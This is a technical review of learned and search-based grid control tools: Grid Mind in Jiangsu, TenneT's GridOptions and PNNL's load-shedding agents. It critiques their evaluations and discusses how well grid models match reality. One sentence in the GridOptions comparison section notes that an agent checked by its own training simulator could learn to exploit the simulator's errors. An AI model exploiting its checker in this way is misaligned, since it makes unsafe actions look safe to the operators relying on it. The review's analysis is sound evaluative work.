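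The training and test data were also poorly separated. The developers made two additional copies of the data, shuffled all the copies together and put 80 per cent into the training set. If the pool held three copies of each snapshot, any snapshot in the test set had a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) of also appearing in the training set. The results for "real-time application" may be less affected, since the agent would have processed those snapshots as they arrived, but the paper doesn't separate results on new snapshots from results on snapshots the agent had already trained on.

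### Whether the agent's actions took effect

The evidence suggests that nobody carried out the agent's actions during those six weeks. Diao and colleagues call their results numerical simulations in a real-time operational environment. They mention closed-loop control only as a separate pilot project, then under way, in which the agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone. One sentence says that the agent adjusts the generators' set points every five minutes, but that could equally describe the simulated episodes.

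The reported savings also suggest that the real grid stayed under its existing controls and that the agent reduced losses only in the power flow program. If the plants had adopted the new set points, each snapshot would have started from losses that the agent had already reduced. Cutting them by another 3.64 per cent every five minutes would have halved them in about an hour and a half, which isn't physically plausible.

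On this reading, Grid Mind ran in shadow mode. In the 2019 design, operators verify each action before it takes effect, but the 2020 paper reports no case of an operator doing so. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations* (2020), a journal letter on Grid Mind, calls it a closed-loop control agent. That term describes the design and is not evidence that the agent controlled generators in Jiangsu.

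The trial therefore shows that the agent could work with live data for six weeks and quickly find set points that looked good in the control centre's model. It doesn't show how the plants would have responded, whether measured voltages would have matched the predicted ones, or what state the grid would have been in after a day of such actions.

### How much the learning contributed

Members of the same team later tested how hard the task was. In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) used 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots from January to March 2020 that each violated a voltage or line limit, and kept 1,000 for testing. They compared SAC with random set points and with imitation learning, in which a neural network learned to copy successful actions from random attempts.

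| Method | Unsolved test cases out of 1,000 | Average attempts per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random set points | 13 | 11.98 |
| SAC, with random variation in its actions | 16 | 2.91 |
| SAC, always taking its preferred action | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Random guessing solved the most cases because it had up to 1,000 attempts at each one. It needed about 12 on average, and the power flow program rejected every failed guess before it could do harm. An operator needs a decision only every five minutes, which is probably enough time to run 12 power flow calculations on a city's grid. Learning reduced the number of attempts, but the high success rate in Jiangsu is weak evidence that reinforcement learning was necessary.

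Zhou and colleagues also found that SAC failed to learn when success earned no reward, no matter how the reward function penalised violations. When the reward for success was large enough, SAC learned even with the same penalty for every failed attempt. They concluded that the agent learned mostly from the final, successful action, which gave them the idea of training on successful actions alone.

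Later work has moved to larger grids, again in simulation. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports numerical experiments on 120,000 snapshots of the East China grid. *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests voltage agents on a model from ISO New England, the grid operator for the north-eastern United States. Shi is one of Grid Mind's developers, so this isn't an independent evaluation of the method. The paper, published five years after the Jiangsu installation, calls real-world use of deep reinforcement learning in grid operations "underexplored" and gives no results from the closed-loop pilot.

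The New England tests do examine whether an agent can handle outages that were not in its training, which the Jiangsu trial left open. Shi and colleagues trained an agent on 20 selected outages of one or two components and then tested it on ten new ones. It corrected the voltages with a single action in all 5,000 test scenarios. The researchers don't compare it with a simple rule or with random attempts, so it is hard to tell how difficult the new outages were.

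### How GridOptions finds its proposals

GridOptions deals with congestion, which arises when planned flows would overload lines. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) explains that Europe's day-ahead electricity market ignores most grid limits inside a price zone. Transmission operators therefore have to remove the resulting overloads afterwards, by redispatch or by cheaper topology actions.

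*C2 - GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the tool, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many developers want to connect solar parks. It suggests opening or closing busbar couplers, the switches that join two busbars in a substation. Operators already check the next day's grid every evening and can wait about an hour for advice, so the tool can search for much longer than a real-time controller can.

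The search has five steps:

1. The tool lists the possible topologies with at most three open couplers. It rejects any that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines or in which a single outage would cut off part of the grid. For the rest, it calculates the DC power flow for each time step of the next day, both for the intact grid and after each single outage.
2. It keeps topologies that stay within the limits, with a preference for those that do so for many hours in a row. If few of them cover some part of the day, it looks for more that do.
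3. It combines these topologies into strategies, each of which specifies a topology for every time step. A shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest sequence for a given set of weights on line loading, switching and the number of open couplers. The tool repeats this with many random sets of weights.
4. It groups similar strategies and selects 20 to 30 that differ in which substations they use and in which objective they serve best.
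5. The commercial simulator that TenneT's operators already use recalculates these strategies with AC power flow, again with single outages.

The busbar split in the earlier three-substation example would fail at the first step, because it left each busbar with only one line.

The weights in the third step determine how much switching a strategy contains. Suppose that opening one coupler would lower the highest line loading from 98 to 88 per cent of its limit for four hours. If each hour adds a penalty equal to the loading times a weight a, and each switching action adds a penalty b, opening the coupler reduces the loading penalty by 4 × 0.10a = 0.4a. The strategy with the lowest total penalty includes this action only if b is less than 0.4a. TenneT shows operators strategies from many different weightings and lets them choose.

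### How operators use it

Operators see the strategies in a table that lists the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each time step. Operators can open a strategy to inspect the loading after each outage and the switch positions. GridOptions is used in an advisory role, and the operators choose the strategy.

Each evening, the installed version runs only the AC calculation, to test a fixed shortlist of strategies against the new forecast. TenneT chose a fixed list because calculating new strategies took too long and operators would have had to study unfamiliar topologies every day. The developers run the full search offline on past days and update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the new strategies with the operators.

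This gives up some performance on unusual days in exchange for topologies that the operators know. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), working outside TenneT, propose a similar design in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*. Operators would choose a small set of topologies in advance for different combinations of wind and demand, to avoid the computational and operational risks of deciding in real time.

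Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieves congestion in several hours of the day. They found a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but give no numbers for it and leave a study of many congested days to a later article. They also do not report how often operators carried out a proposal or how much money it saved. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) repeats the 10 to 20 per cent figure without measuring it again.

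TenneT chose a search method for GridOptions, although Viebahn had also worked on a learned one. He co-wrote *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, in which an agent trained on a single scenario kept a 14-bus grid running for a week in 965 of 1,000 test scenarios. GridOptions uses no learned policy, but its developers mention machine learning as a way to speed up the calculations.

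Random weights don't guarantee that the search finds the best strategies. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, solved a similar problem exactly by treating consecutive hours with the same topology as one block. For a highly congested day on the Dutch grid, their method found every plan that no other plan beats on all four of TenneT's objectives. This took under three minutes, not counting the power flow calculations. Some of these plans removed all overloads in the DC model with little switching, and an evolutionary search had missed them. The team, which includes TenneT staff, didn't compare the method with GridOptions itself, so it is still unknown how much GridOptions misses.

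### What the power flow check covers

| | Grid Mind in Jiangsu | GridOptions at TenneT |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Learned policy | Search and optimisation |
| Actions | Voltage set points of five plants | Busbar couplers in nine substations |
| Input | Snapshot of the present grid | Forecast for the next day |
| Final check | AC power flow on the intact grid | AC power flow on the intact grid and after single outages |
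| Use of the output | Apparently only evaluated | Operators choose whether to act on it |
| Main result | 1,014 of 1,019 voltage problems solved in the model | 10 to 20 per cent lower loading on congested lines |

Checking every proposal in simulation makes its source less important. Whether a bad set point comes from a neural network or a random guess, the simulation shows a broken limit, and the control room can discard the proposal. This protects the grid from a bad controller but not from errors in the grid model, which can make a harmful action look safe. In Jiangsu, the agent trained on the same program that checked its proposals, so it could also have learned to exploit such errors.

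Shi and colleagues tested part of this problem by training agents on models with wrong line impedances and then testing them on the correct model. In the worst case, every line had a random error of up to 20 per cent. On a 200-bus grid, these agents corrected voltages almost as well as agents trained on the correct model, but did less well at reducing losses. This is encouraging for voltage control, but wrong impedances are only one possible model error, and the "real" grid in the test was also a simulation.

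Another problem with GridOptions is that it plans with forecasts. Viebahn and colleagues call day-ahead data "usually flawed" and want to recalculate the strategies afterwards with snapshots of the real grid, which would show how much of the predicted relief remains. They also plan to add checks on voltage and phase angle to give operators more assurance that they can operate a coupler. Even a plan without overloads may fail on stability or protection, as Groeneveld and colleagues point out, so the AC check isn't sufficient on its own.

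Neither team describes a score that its tool had to reach before installation. Grid Mind's published tests used the 14-bus grid, and the evidence from Jiangsu came only after the control centre had installed the tool. This was acceptable if, as it seems, the outputs did not affect the grid. TenneT expected more of GridOptions because operators were meant to act on its advice. The tool had to use operational grid models and forecasts, show results from the operators' own simulator, include busbar failures in its outage analysis, and compare its strategies with those operators already knew.

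### Other operators' trials

Other operators are working on similar tools, mostly at an earlier stage. A benchmarking report published by NESO, the electricity system operator for Great Britain, describes DC search followed by an AC check as a mature method that all the vendors in the study can offer. Only a few transmission operators had begun implementing machine learning for topology. The report also found that user interfaces weren't developed enough for control rooms and that the tools weren't connected to operators' energy management systems.

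*Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a German project to train a topology agent and test it on real grids, with a control-room recommender as a future goal. *InnOpTEM*, another German project, compares four ways of adding topology actions to congestion management. One uses several learned agents, and all four serve mainly as decision support for now.

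Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, dealt more directly with what simulations leave out. The team, which includes staff of TenneT and the transmission company Elia Group, showed operators proposed topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the search, so that later searches would avoid topologies that pass the power flow check but that operators would refuse to use.

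## Emergency load shedding: learned control within seconds and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Operators have an evening to consider GridOptions' proposals, but after some faults a grid must be stabilized within seconds. The last resort is load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory, has worked with Google and others on reinforcement learning agents that decide where, when and how much load to shed. All the results below come from offline simulation.

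### Why voltage stays low after a fault

A short circuit pulls down the voltage around it until protection equipment disconnects the fault, normally within three or four cycles, or about 0.06 seconds. The voltage usually recovers at once, but air conditioners can prevent this. The torque of a compressor motor falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so at 45 per cent of nominal voltage the motor has about 20 per cent of its normal torque and can stall. A stalled motor draws several times its usual current, much of it reactive, and thousands of stalled motors keep the voltage low after the fault is disconnected.

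Engineers call this fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) write in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it has occurred at many US utilities and that the risk is growing as more homes install air conditioning. They use a planning standard that requires the voltage to return to 80 per cent of nominal within 0.33 seconds of the fault clearing, 90 per cent within 0.5 seconds and 95 per cent within 1.5 seconds.

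Most utilities rely on relays that follow a fixed rule. If the voltage at a substation stays below a threshold for a set time, the relay disconnects a set share of the load there. Relays act quickly but do not coordinate, so they may shed load where it does little good. Model-predictive control (MPC) coordinates load shedding by using a model of the grid to predict the effects of possible actions and solving an optimisation problem to choose among them, but this takes a lot of computing time.

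### Why power flow is not enough

Power flow gives only the steady state, which is enough for a busbar change that will stay in place for hours. After a fault, the controller has to influence which state the grid settles into, and that depends on what happens in the first fractions of a second. Engineers therefore use a dynamic simulation, which solves two sets of equations together:

dx/dt = f(x, y, d, a)

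0 = g(x, y, d, a)

Here x contains the quantities that take time to change, such as generator speeds; y contains the voltages; d is the fault; and a is the control action. The simulator uses the first set of equations to advance x by a small time step, solves the second for the voltages, and repeats.

In the motor model, a motor stalls if its voltage stays below V_stall for longer than T_stall. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* (2021), another paper from the PNNL team, uses training values of 45 per cent of nominal voltage for V_stall and 0.032 seconds for T_stall. With these values, a fault that holds the voltage at 40 per cent for 0.06 seconds stalls the motors, and the controller may have to shed load. If T_stall is instead 0.075 seconds, one of the paper's test values, the same motors keep running and nobody needs to lose power. A power flow calculation can't distinguish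 these cases because it doesn't model change over time.

Training an agent takes a lot of computing time. In the 2019 tests, the simulator advanced in steps of 0.002 seconds and the agent made a decision every 0.1 seconds, so an eight-second event takes 4,000 simulation steps and 80 decisions. The agent must learn from a very large number of such events.

### Tests on 39 buses

Huang and colleagues built Reinforcement Learning for Grid Control (RLGC), an open-source platform that connects standard learning algorithms to a dynamic grid simulator. They first trained an agent to operate a dynamic brake, a large resistor that absorbs surplus energy so that generators don't lose synchronism after a fault. With the agent operating the brake, their four-generator grid stayed stable in all 220 test scenarios, which had faults of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds at ten different buses. Without the brake, the longest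 fault the grid could withstand at the bus used for training was 0.583 seconds.

The load-shedding agent controlled three buses on a standard 39-bus grid. Half of the load at each was air-conditioner motors. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent could shed 20 per cent of the original load at any of the three buses. Its reward at each step was

r = c₁ ΣΔV − c₂ ΣΔP − c₃u,

where ΔV is zero or negative and measures how far a voltage is below the standard, ΔP is the load shed, and u penalises pointless actions, such as shedding load on a healthy grid. If any voltage was still below 95 per cent four seconds after the fault cleared, the reward was −1,000. The researchers chose the weights partly by trial and error, so when one controller beats another on this score, the result depends on how they balanced low voltage against lost load.

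The agent was trained on faults at three buses and tested on 960 scenarios with 30 fault locations, four fault durations and four new load levels. It scored higher than the relays in 92 per cent of the 462 scenarios that required load shedding. In one of those scenarios, it shed about 135 MW less than the relays and met the voltage standard, which the relays failed to meet.

MPC needed an average of 23.73 seconds of computing for an eight-second event, so it was useful only as a benchmark. The agent needed 0.13 seconds. Huang and colleagues say this leaves time for operators to verify its actions when necessary, which is hard to believe when the agent makes a decision every tenth of a second. Operators could approve the policy in advance, but once a fault occurs, the policy would have to run in a closed loop.

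### Larger grids and faster training

The 39-bus agent took 21 hours to train. To make larger grids practical, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Load Shedding for Emergency Voltage Control*, developed an algorithm called parallel augmented random search (PARS). It makes random changes to the weights of the neural network, tries each change and its opposite on a set of simulated faults, and moves the weights towards the changes that earned more:

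θ_new = θ + (α / bσ) Σ (r⁺ − r⁻) δ

θ is the set of weights, δ is a random direction, and r⁺ and r⁻ are the average rewards after changing the weights in that direction and in the opposite one. The sum covers the b best directions, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and α sets the step size. The simulations are independent, so they can run on many processors at once. Going from 3 to 1,152 processor cores made training 136 times faster and cut the time for a 300-bus grid from about 40 days to less than 10 hours.

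On that grid, the agent could shed load at 46 buses. Across 170 test faults, it scored higher than the relays in 98.8 per cent and higher than a PPO agent in 95.3 per cent. Its results were comparable to those of MPC, but it took 0.72 seconds of computing time, while MPC took 63.31 seconds.

The relays were a weak baseline, though. They shed 20 per cent of a bus's load when its voltage stayed below 70 per cent for 0.33 seconds, below 80 per cent for 0.5 seconds or below 90 per cent for 1.5 seconds. A voltage stuck at 92 per cent triggers none of these rules, yet after four seconds it incurs the failure penalty, set at −10,000 points for this grid. In more than half of the test cases, the agent beat the relays by more than 10,000 points, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the relays had failed to restore the voltage. Some of that advantage may come from relay settings that don't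 match the scoring standard, and Huang and colleagues didn't test relays adjusted to match it.

The largest test with detailed published results used a synthetic grid of Texas with more than 3,000 buses. In *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained separate policies for the main load centres, trained each one further on the cases it handled poorly, and then trained them all together. Training took 110 hours on 840 cores. The team tested the policies on 56,000 scenarios with new fault locations and new levels of generation and demand, and reports that the policies shed 26 per cent less load than the relays on average. In one case, the policies shed about 1,300 MW and met the standard, while the relays shed more than 1,750 MW and did not.

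According to the paper's abstract, the learned control beat the relays in 99.7 per cent of test scenarios, but this figure matches the result on the training scenarios. The body of the paper gives 94.1 per cent for the 37,038 test scenarios that required load shedding. The relays did at least as well in the other 2,170 or so. The learned control also shed load in 48 of the 18,962 scenarios that required none.

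| Test grid | Test cases | Better than relays | Compared with MPC | Load behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 462 | 92.2% | Better in 57.2% of cases with correct motor parameters, 90.6% with a 10 per cent error | As in training, or two parameters 10 per cent higher |
| 300 buses | 170 | 98.8% | Comparable | As in training |
| Synthetic Texas | 37,038 | 94.1% | Not tested | As in training |

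*For the 39-bus and Texas grids, the table counts only cases that required load shedding.*

Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021) reported similar results in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They combined a learned policy with an expert system, and the combined controller acted sooner and more effectively than a conventional relay in their case studies.

### Loads that behave differently from the model

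A utility knows its lines and generators fairly well, but it can't know exactly how many air conditioners are running in a city or how each will react to a dip in voltage. A single motor model represents them all. The Texas tests varied the faults and operating conditions widely but used one dynamic model throughout, which Huang and colleagues note follows industry practice. The 56,000 scenarios therefore don't show what would happen if the motors stalled sooner or more often than the model predicts.

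In about half of the 39-bus study's scenarios, the researchers raised both T_stall and V_stall by 10 per cent to imitate a modelling error. MPC kept planning with the old values, and the share of cases in which the learned agent beat it rose from 57 to 91 per cent. The researchers conclude that the agent is more robust because it doesn't use a model when it chooses an action.

This conclusion is plausible, since the agent responds to the voltages it observes. But the agent was trained in a simulator with the old values, so it is not independent of the model. The change was also mild, because a higher V_stall makes motors stall more easily and a longer T_stall partly offsets this. The number of scenarios that required load shedding rose only from 229 to 233 out of 480. The paper gives only a combined result against the relays, so readers can't tell how much the agent's own performance suffered.

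**Domain randomisation** is one way to prepare an agent for such differences. Developers vary the simulator's settings during training so that the agent can't rely on any single version. Let J(θ, E) be the expected total reward of a policy with weights θ in a simulated environment E. The goal of training is then to find the θ that gives the highest average J over many environments.

PNNL's researchers used this method mainly for faults. The 300-bus agent trained on 27 combinations of fault location and duration, including some with no fault, and did well on faults at other buses. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 paper reports a second agent trained without the variation, so the size of its effect is unknown. The agents in both papers also did not train on varied motor parameters, where randomisation might help most.

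Randomisation has a cost, because a policy that must work everywhere may be too cautious. In an invented example, a controller faces one of two equally likely grids and can't tell which:

| | Small cut in load | Large cut in load |
|---|---|---|
| Few motors stall | −1 | −3 |
| Many motors stall | −10 | −3 |

The small cut scores −5.5 on average and the large cut −3, so randomised training favours the large cut, even though it sheds too much load on half the grids. A controller that could identify its grid would average −2. Real agents are somewhere in between, because they can partly infer the state of the motors from the voltages.

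**Fast adaptation** tries to supply the missing knowledge. *Learning and Fast Adaptation for Grid Emergency Control* uses meta-learning, which trains a policy so that developers can adjust it quickly to a new situation. The policy receives a short list of numbers, c, as an extra input, and behaves differently for different values of c. Training looks for the weights that give the highest average of

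max over c of J(c, θ, E).

The developers alternate between finding the best c for each environment and using PARS to improve the weights. The day before, they train the policy on a range of forecast conditions. An hour ahead, they keep the weights fixed and search only for the c that works best in a simulation of the latest forecast. The targets were less than 24 hours for training, less than an hour for adaptation and 0.0125 seconds of computing per decision.

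The paper also has a more demanding test of load behaviour. It lists one set of motor parameters for training and four for testing. Air-conditioner motors make up 44 per cent of the load in the training set and between 35 and 55 per cent in the test sets. In all four test sets, the motors take longer to stall than in training, which makes the test easier, but three of the sets have a higher V_stall, which makes it harder.

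The Texas study used a policy trained with this method but compared it only with relays, so its 26 per cent saving is the effect of the whole system and doesn't show how much adaptation contributed.

This kind of adaptation is also limited when loads are unknown, because the search for c takes place in a simulator and the developers must specify how the motors will behave. If that forecast is wrong, the policy adapts to a grid that differs from the real one. The method is better suited to changes in demand and generation, which operators can forecast an hour ahead, than to motor parameters that nobody has measured.

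### Safety constraints and backup relays

A penalty in the reward discourages low voltage but doesn't rule it out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) adds a safety constraint to the random search and tests the method on the 39-bus grid, including on faults absent from the training set. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) instead uses a barrier function, a term that grows steeply as the voltage approaches a limit, so the agent learns to keep the voltage away from that limit. Both methods depend on the grid's simulated response, so an error in the load model can also undermine the safety constraint.

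Backup relays depend less on the simulator. In the Texas study, the learned policy acts first, and the existing relays remain in place with longer delays in case it fails. The researchers included these relays in the training simulation so that the policy could learn to work alongside them. The relays protect the grid if the policy sheds too little load, but they can't undo a decision to shed too much.

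PNNL has also tried to speed up training by changing the simulator. *Efficient Learning of Power Grid Voltage Control Strategies* (2024) identifies conventional simulation as the main bottleneck and replaces it with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network approximates a simulator that already approximates the grid, so developers should at least test the trained agent again in the original simulator.

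### The HADREC project

Much of this work belonged to a project called HADREC, which the US energy research agency ARPA-E funded from August 2019 to November 2022. The partners included Google, the software company V&R Energy and the utility PacifiCorp. The final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes tests on a synthetic 2,000-bus grid and on a 20,000-bus model of a real system, with data from PacifiCorp. The team also connected its software to V&R Energy's commercial tool for estimating the state of the grid, and ran the agent on both the utility's data and the tool's estimates.

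Using PacifiCorp's models and data, the team reports improvements over current industrial practice of about 20 per cent in response time and 70 per cent in "tripped generator output". The second figure presumably means that the system disconnected less generation. The report doesn't define either measure or give the number of scenarios covered, so these figures are much weaker evidence than the detailed results on synthetic grids.

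Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2021) presented HADREC as a decision support tool for control rooms, where operators now respond to alarms by hand. Advising operators may work for events that develop over minutes, but the advice would come too late for stalled motors, because the standard requires the voltage to return to 80 per cent within a third of a second. The final report mentions no live trial or hardware-in-the-loop test, and it lists no follow-on funding.

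### How hardware-in-the-loop tests work

In RLGC, the agent and the simulator exchange data in a computer's memory, and the simulated grid pauses while the agent calculates, whereas a real grid keeps changing. A hardware-in-the-loop test reproduces this time constraint by running the controller on its own equipment, connected to a real-time simulator.

A real-time simulator uses a fixed time step and must finish the calculations for each step within that amount of real time. With a step of 50 microseconds, for example, it has 50 microseconds to compute the next state of the grid and exchange signals. If it takes longer, the simulated grid falls behind and the test is no longer valid. Ordinary simulation software can take longer when a step is harder to compute. To meet the real-time deadline, engineers often have to choose between simulating a small grid in fine detail and a large one in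 a simpler form.

In each cycle, the simulator sends voltages and currents to the controller as electrical signals or network messages. The controller measures them, calculates a response and sends back a command, which the simulator applies at a later step.

In controller hardware-in-the-loop tests, the simulator and the physical controller exchange only signals. *Dominant Transient Stability of the Co-located PLL-Based Grid-Following Renewable Plant* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The simulator models a renewable power plant and the surrounding grid, while the controllers for the plant's power converters run on physical processor boards. The boards receive the simulated voltages and currents and return switching signals at 30 kilohertz. For wide-area control, *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) runs the 39-bus grid on a real-time simulator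 and sends measurements from every generator through a standard industrial protocol. It studies what happens when an attacker falsifies those measurements and, like the first setup, does not test a learned controller.

In power hardware-in-the-loop, an amplifier turns the simulated voltage into a real one and supplies a physical device, whose current the simulator then reads back. The connection can itself cause trouble. Suppose the simulated grid has impedance Z_g, the device has impedance Z_d, and the measured current reaches the simulator one step late. Then the voltage at the device follows

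v(n+1) = V − (Z_g / Z_d) v(n),

where V is the voltage of the grid source. Any error in v is multiplied by −Z_g/Z_d at every step. If the grid's impedance is twice the device's, an error of 1 volt becomes 2, then 4, then 8, although the same device would work perfectly well on a real grid. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (2025) designs an interface to avoid this problem, and tests it with an amplifier that drives real heaters.

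### What a rig could reveal about a load-shedding agent

Delay is probably the most serious problem. An agent that decides every 0.1 seconds can act at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds after a fault clears, all before the standard's first deadline at 0.33 seconds. If measurement, communication and opening the circuit breaker take 0.15 seconds, only the first two decisions take effect in time. The agent also makes each decision before it can measure the effect of the previous one, so it may order a second cut when the first was enough. Training with the same delay would help, but developers need to measure it first.

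Lost messages could do more damage, though less often. The 300-bus agent takes 200 numbers as input at every step, 154 of them voltages. If one is missing, the software has to substitute a value. A zero would look like a severe fault, while repeating the last value could hide a real one. The 2019 study added 1 per cent random noise to the observations in some tests, but didn't remove any observations.

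Quantisation, the rounding of a continuous signal to digital values, should matter much less. A 12-bit converter that covers voltages from zero to twice nominal has 4,096 levels, spaced about 0.05 per cent of nominal voltage apart. This spacing is far smaller than the noise that the 39-bus agent tolerated.

There appears to be no published hardware-in-the-loop test of a learned controller for a transmission grid. The closest work is *SafePowerGraph-HIL* (Ma, Ghamizi and Cao, 2025), which simulated a nine-bus grid in real time and sent the grid's measurements through a standard utility data system to a cloud database. A neural network then estimated the state of the grid. This tests the network on data that arrives as it would in practice, but the network takes no actions, so its errors and delays can't affect the simulated grid.

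A hardware-in-the-loop test of the 39-bus agent would be a sensible next step, since engineers already run that grid on real-time simulators. It would show whether the agent still meets the voltage standard with realistic delays and missing data. It would not reduce the uncertainty about loads, because the rig would use the same equations for the motors. Connecting a few real air conditioners through an amplifier would test those equations for individual machines, but engineers would still have to guess how a whole city of them behaves. To find out, they need records of real disturbances, which grid models have sometimes failed to reproduce.

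## Grid events that simulations failed to reproduce

Engineers found serious errors in their grid models after the outage in western North America on 10 August 1996 and after the loss of solar generation near Odessa, Texas, in 2021 and 2022. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a less clear case, but investigators found behaviour that a model built from the grid's written rules would have got wrong.

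No AI controller caused any of these events. They matter here because developers train and test controllers on the same kinds of model.

### How engineers validate a grid model

*Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) outlines the basic method. Engineers pick a disturbance that their model should be able to reproduce. They set up a power flow case that matches the grid just before the disturbance, simulate the same faults and trips in the same order, and compare the simulated curves with the recorded ones. The recordings often come from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure voltage and current many times a second and timestamp each measurement using a common clock.

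Event playback tests the model of a single power plant. Engineers feed the voltage and frequency recorded at the plant's grid connection into the model and check whether it produces the same active and reactive power as the real plant did. They don't need to model the rest of the grid, so a mismatch suggests an error in the plant model or the measurements.

One common measure of the mismatch is the root-mean-square error,

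E(θ) = √[(1/N) Σ (P̂ₖ(θ) − Pₖ)²],

where Pₖ is the recorded power at sample k, P̂ₖ(θ) is the simulated power, N is the number of samples and θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the settings of a voltage regulator. Parameter tuning, or calibration, is the search for the θ that makes E smallest. A small E doesn't guarantee that the model behaves correctly. At the start of an oscillation, a simulated swing that is dying out looks much like a real one that is growing.

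Engineers also have to repeat the comparison. Allen and Kosterev point out that generators and loads change over time, and that errors that seem insignificant individually add up until the model no longer matches the real grid.

### The western outage of 10 August 1996

On August 10, 1996, a hot Saturday, a lot of power was flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California, mainly over a group of AC lines and a direct-current (DC) line to Los Angeles. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstruct that day's outage in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked for the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

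At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree, and the electricity jumped across. Its power moved to other lines and voltages fell. Five minutes later, two smaller lines failed and thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip because their protection malfunctioned. Power then swung back and forth along the route to California about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the AC lines to California disconnected at 15:48:52. The western grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

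Kosterev and colleagues first simulated these events with the standard planning model, which combined data from the individual utilities. In the simulation, the swings died out, the voltage did not decay, and the DC line carried constant power. The simulated frequency dip after the McNary trips was only 60 per cent as deep as the real one.

Engineers describe how fast such swings grow or shrink by their damping ratio ζ. From one swing to the next, their size changes by a factor of

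exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²)).

Kosterev and colleagues measured the damping ratio just before the break-up as −7.62 per cent, which means each swing was about 62 per cent larger than the last. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers from Powertech Labs put the standard model's damping ratio at 8.1 per cent, which would make each swing about 40 per cent smaller than the last.

The BPA team changed five parts of the model before the simulation matched the recordings.

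| Part of the model | Standard model | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| DC line to Los Angeles | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls |
| Automatic generation control | Left out | Added at three hydroelectric plants |
| Large steam turbines | Raised output when frequency fell | No immediate response |
| Voltage control on the lower Columbia | Did not reflect plant-wide controls and generator limits | Added, along with one operator's manual intervention |
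| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | Constant current | A mix of motors and other loads |

The model of the DC line had to be more detailed because the line's converters reached their limits as the AC voltage fell. They could no longer hold the power constant, and the line began to amplify the swings. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants to restore frequency and scheduled flows. It replaced much of the lost McNary output with power from further up the Columbia, which put more load on lines that were already stressed. Planners usually leave this control out of dynamic simulations.

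Correcting the model of the steam turbines brought the simulated frequency very close to the recorded one. In many large plants, the boiler takes minutes to respond to a fall in frequency, so the plants did not supply the extra power that the standard model included.

| | Recorded | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After automatic generation control responded | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
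| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Besides damping, Kosterev and colleagues required the simulation to reproduce the DC line's change from constant to oscillating power, the average course of voltages, flows and frequency, and the timing of the swings at different places on the grid. These criteria are harder to meet by accident than a small average error, because the model has to reproduce how the instability developed.

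John Hauer of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote in the printed discussion that a working group had reported nearly all of the errors years earlier, with the possible exception of the DC line. The BPA team replied that recommendations from the industry's working groups had been approved but not implemented.

### Two models that fit the same outage

The loads were the weakest part of the corrected model. After the other four changes, the simulation still had more damping than the real grid, so the BPA team changed the loads until it matched. Including motors was reasonable because air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running across the region, but the team had to estimate how many.

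The Powertech engineers reproduced the growing oscillations without motor models, instead assuming that much of the load drew constant power whatever the voltage. They found that the instability would have occurred even with much healthier voltages, but that adjusting the stabilisers at three power plants in Southern California would have prevented it. The BPA team, by contrast, found that extra capacitors in the Northwest, which shorten the electrical distance between north and south and support voltage, could have prevented it.

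Kosterev and colleagues objected that Powertech had chosen its load model to produce the oscillations, without regard to what the loads probably were. They warned that a model that fits well under one condition may not fit well under others, a criticism that applies to any tuned model, including their own.

A simple load model shows why. Suppose a load draws 1,000 MW at nominal voltage, and its power at voltage V (as a fraction of nominal) is

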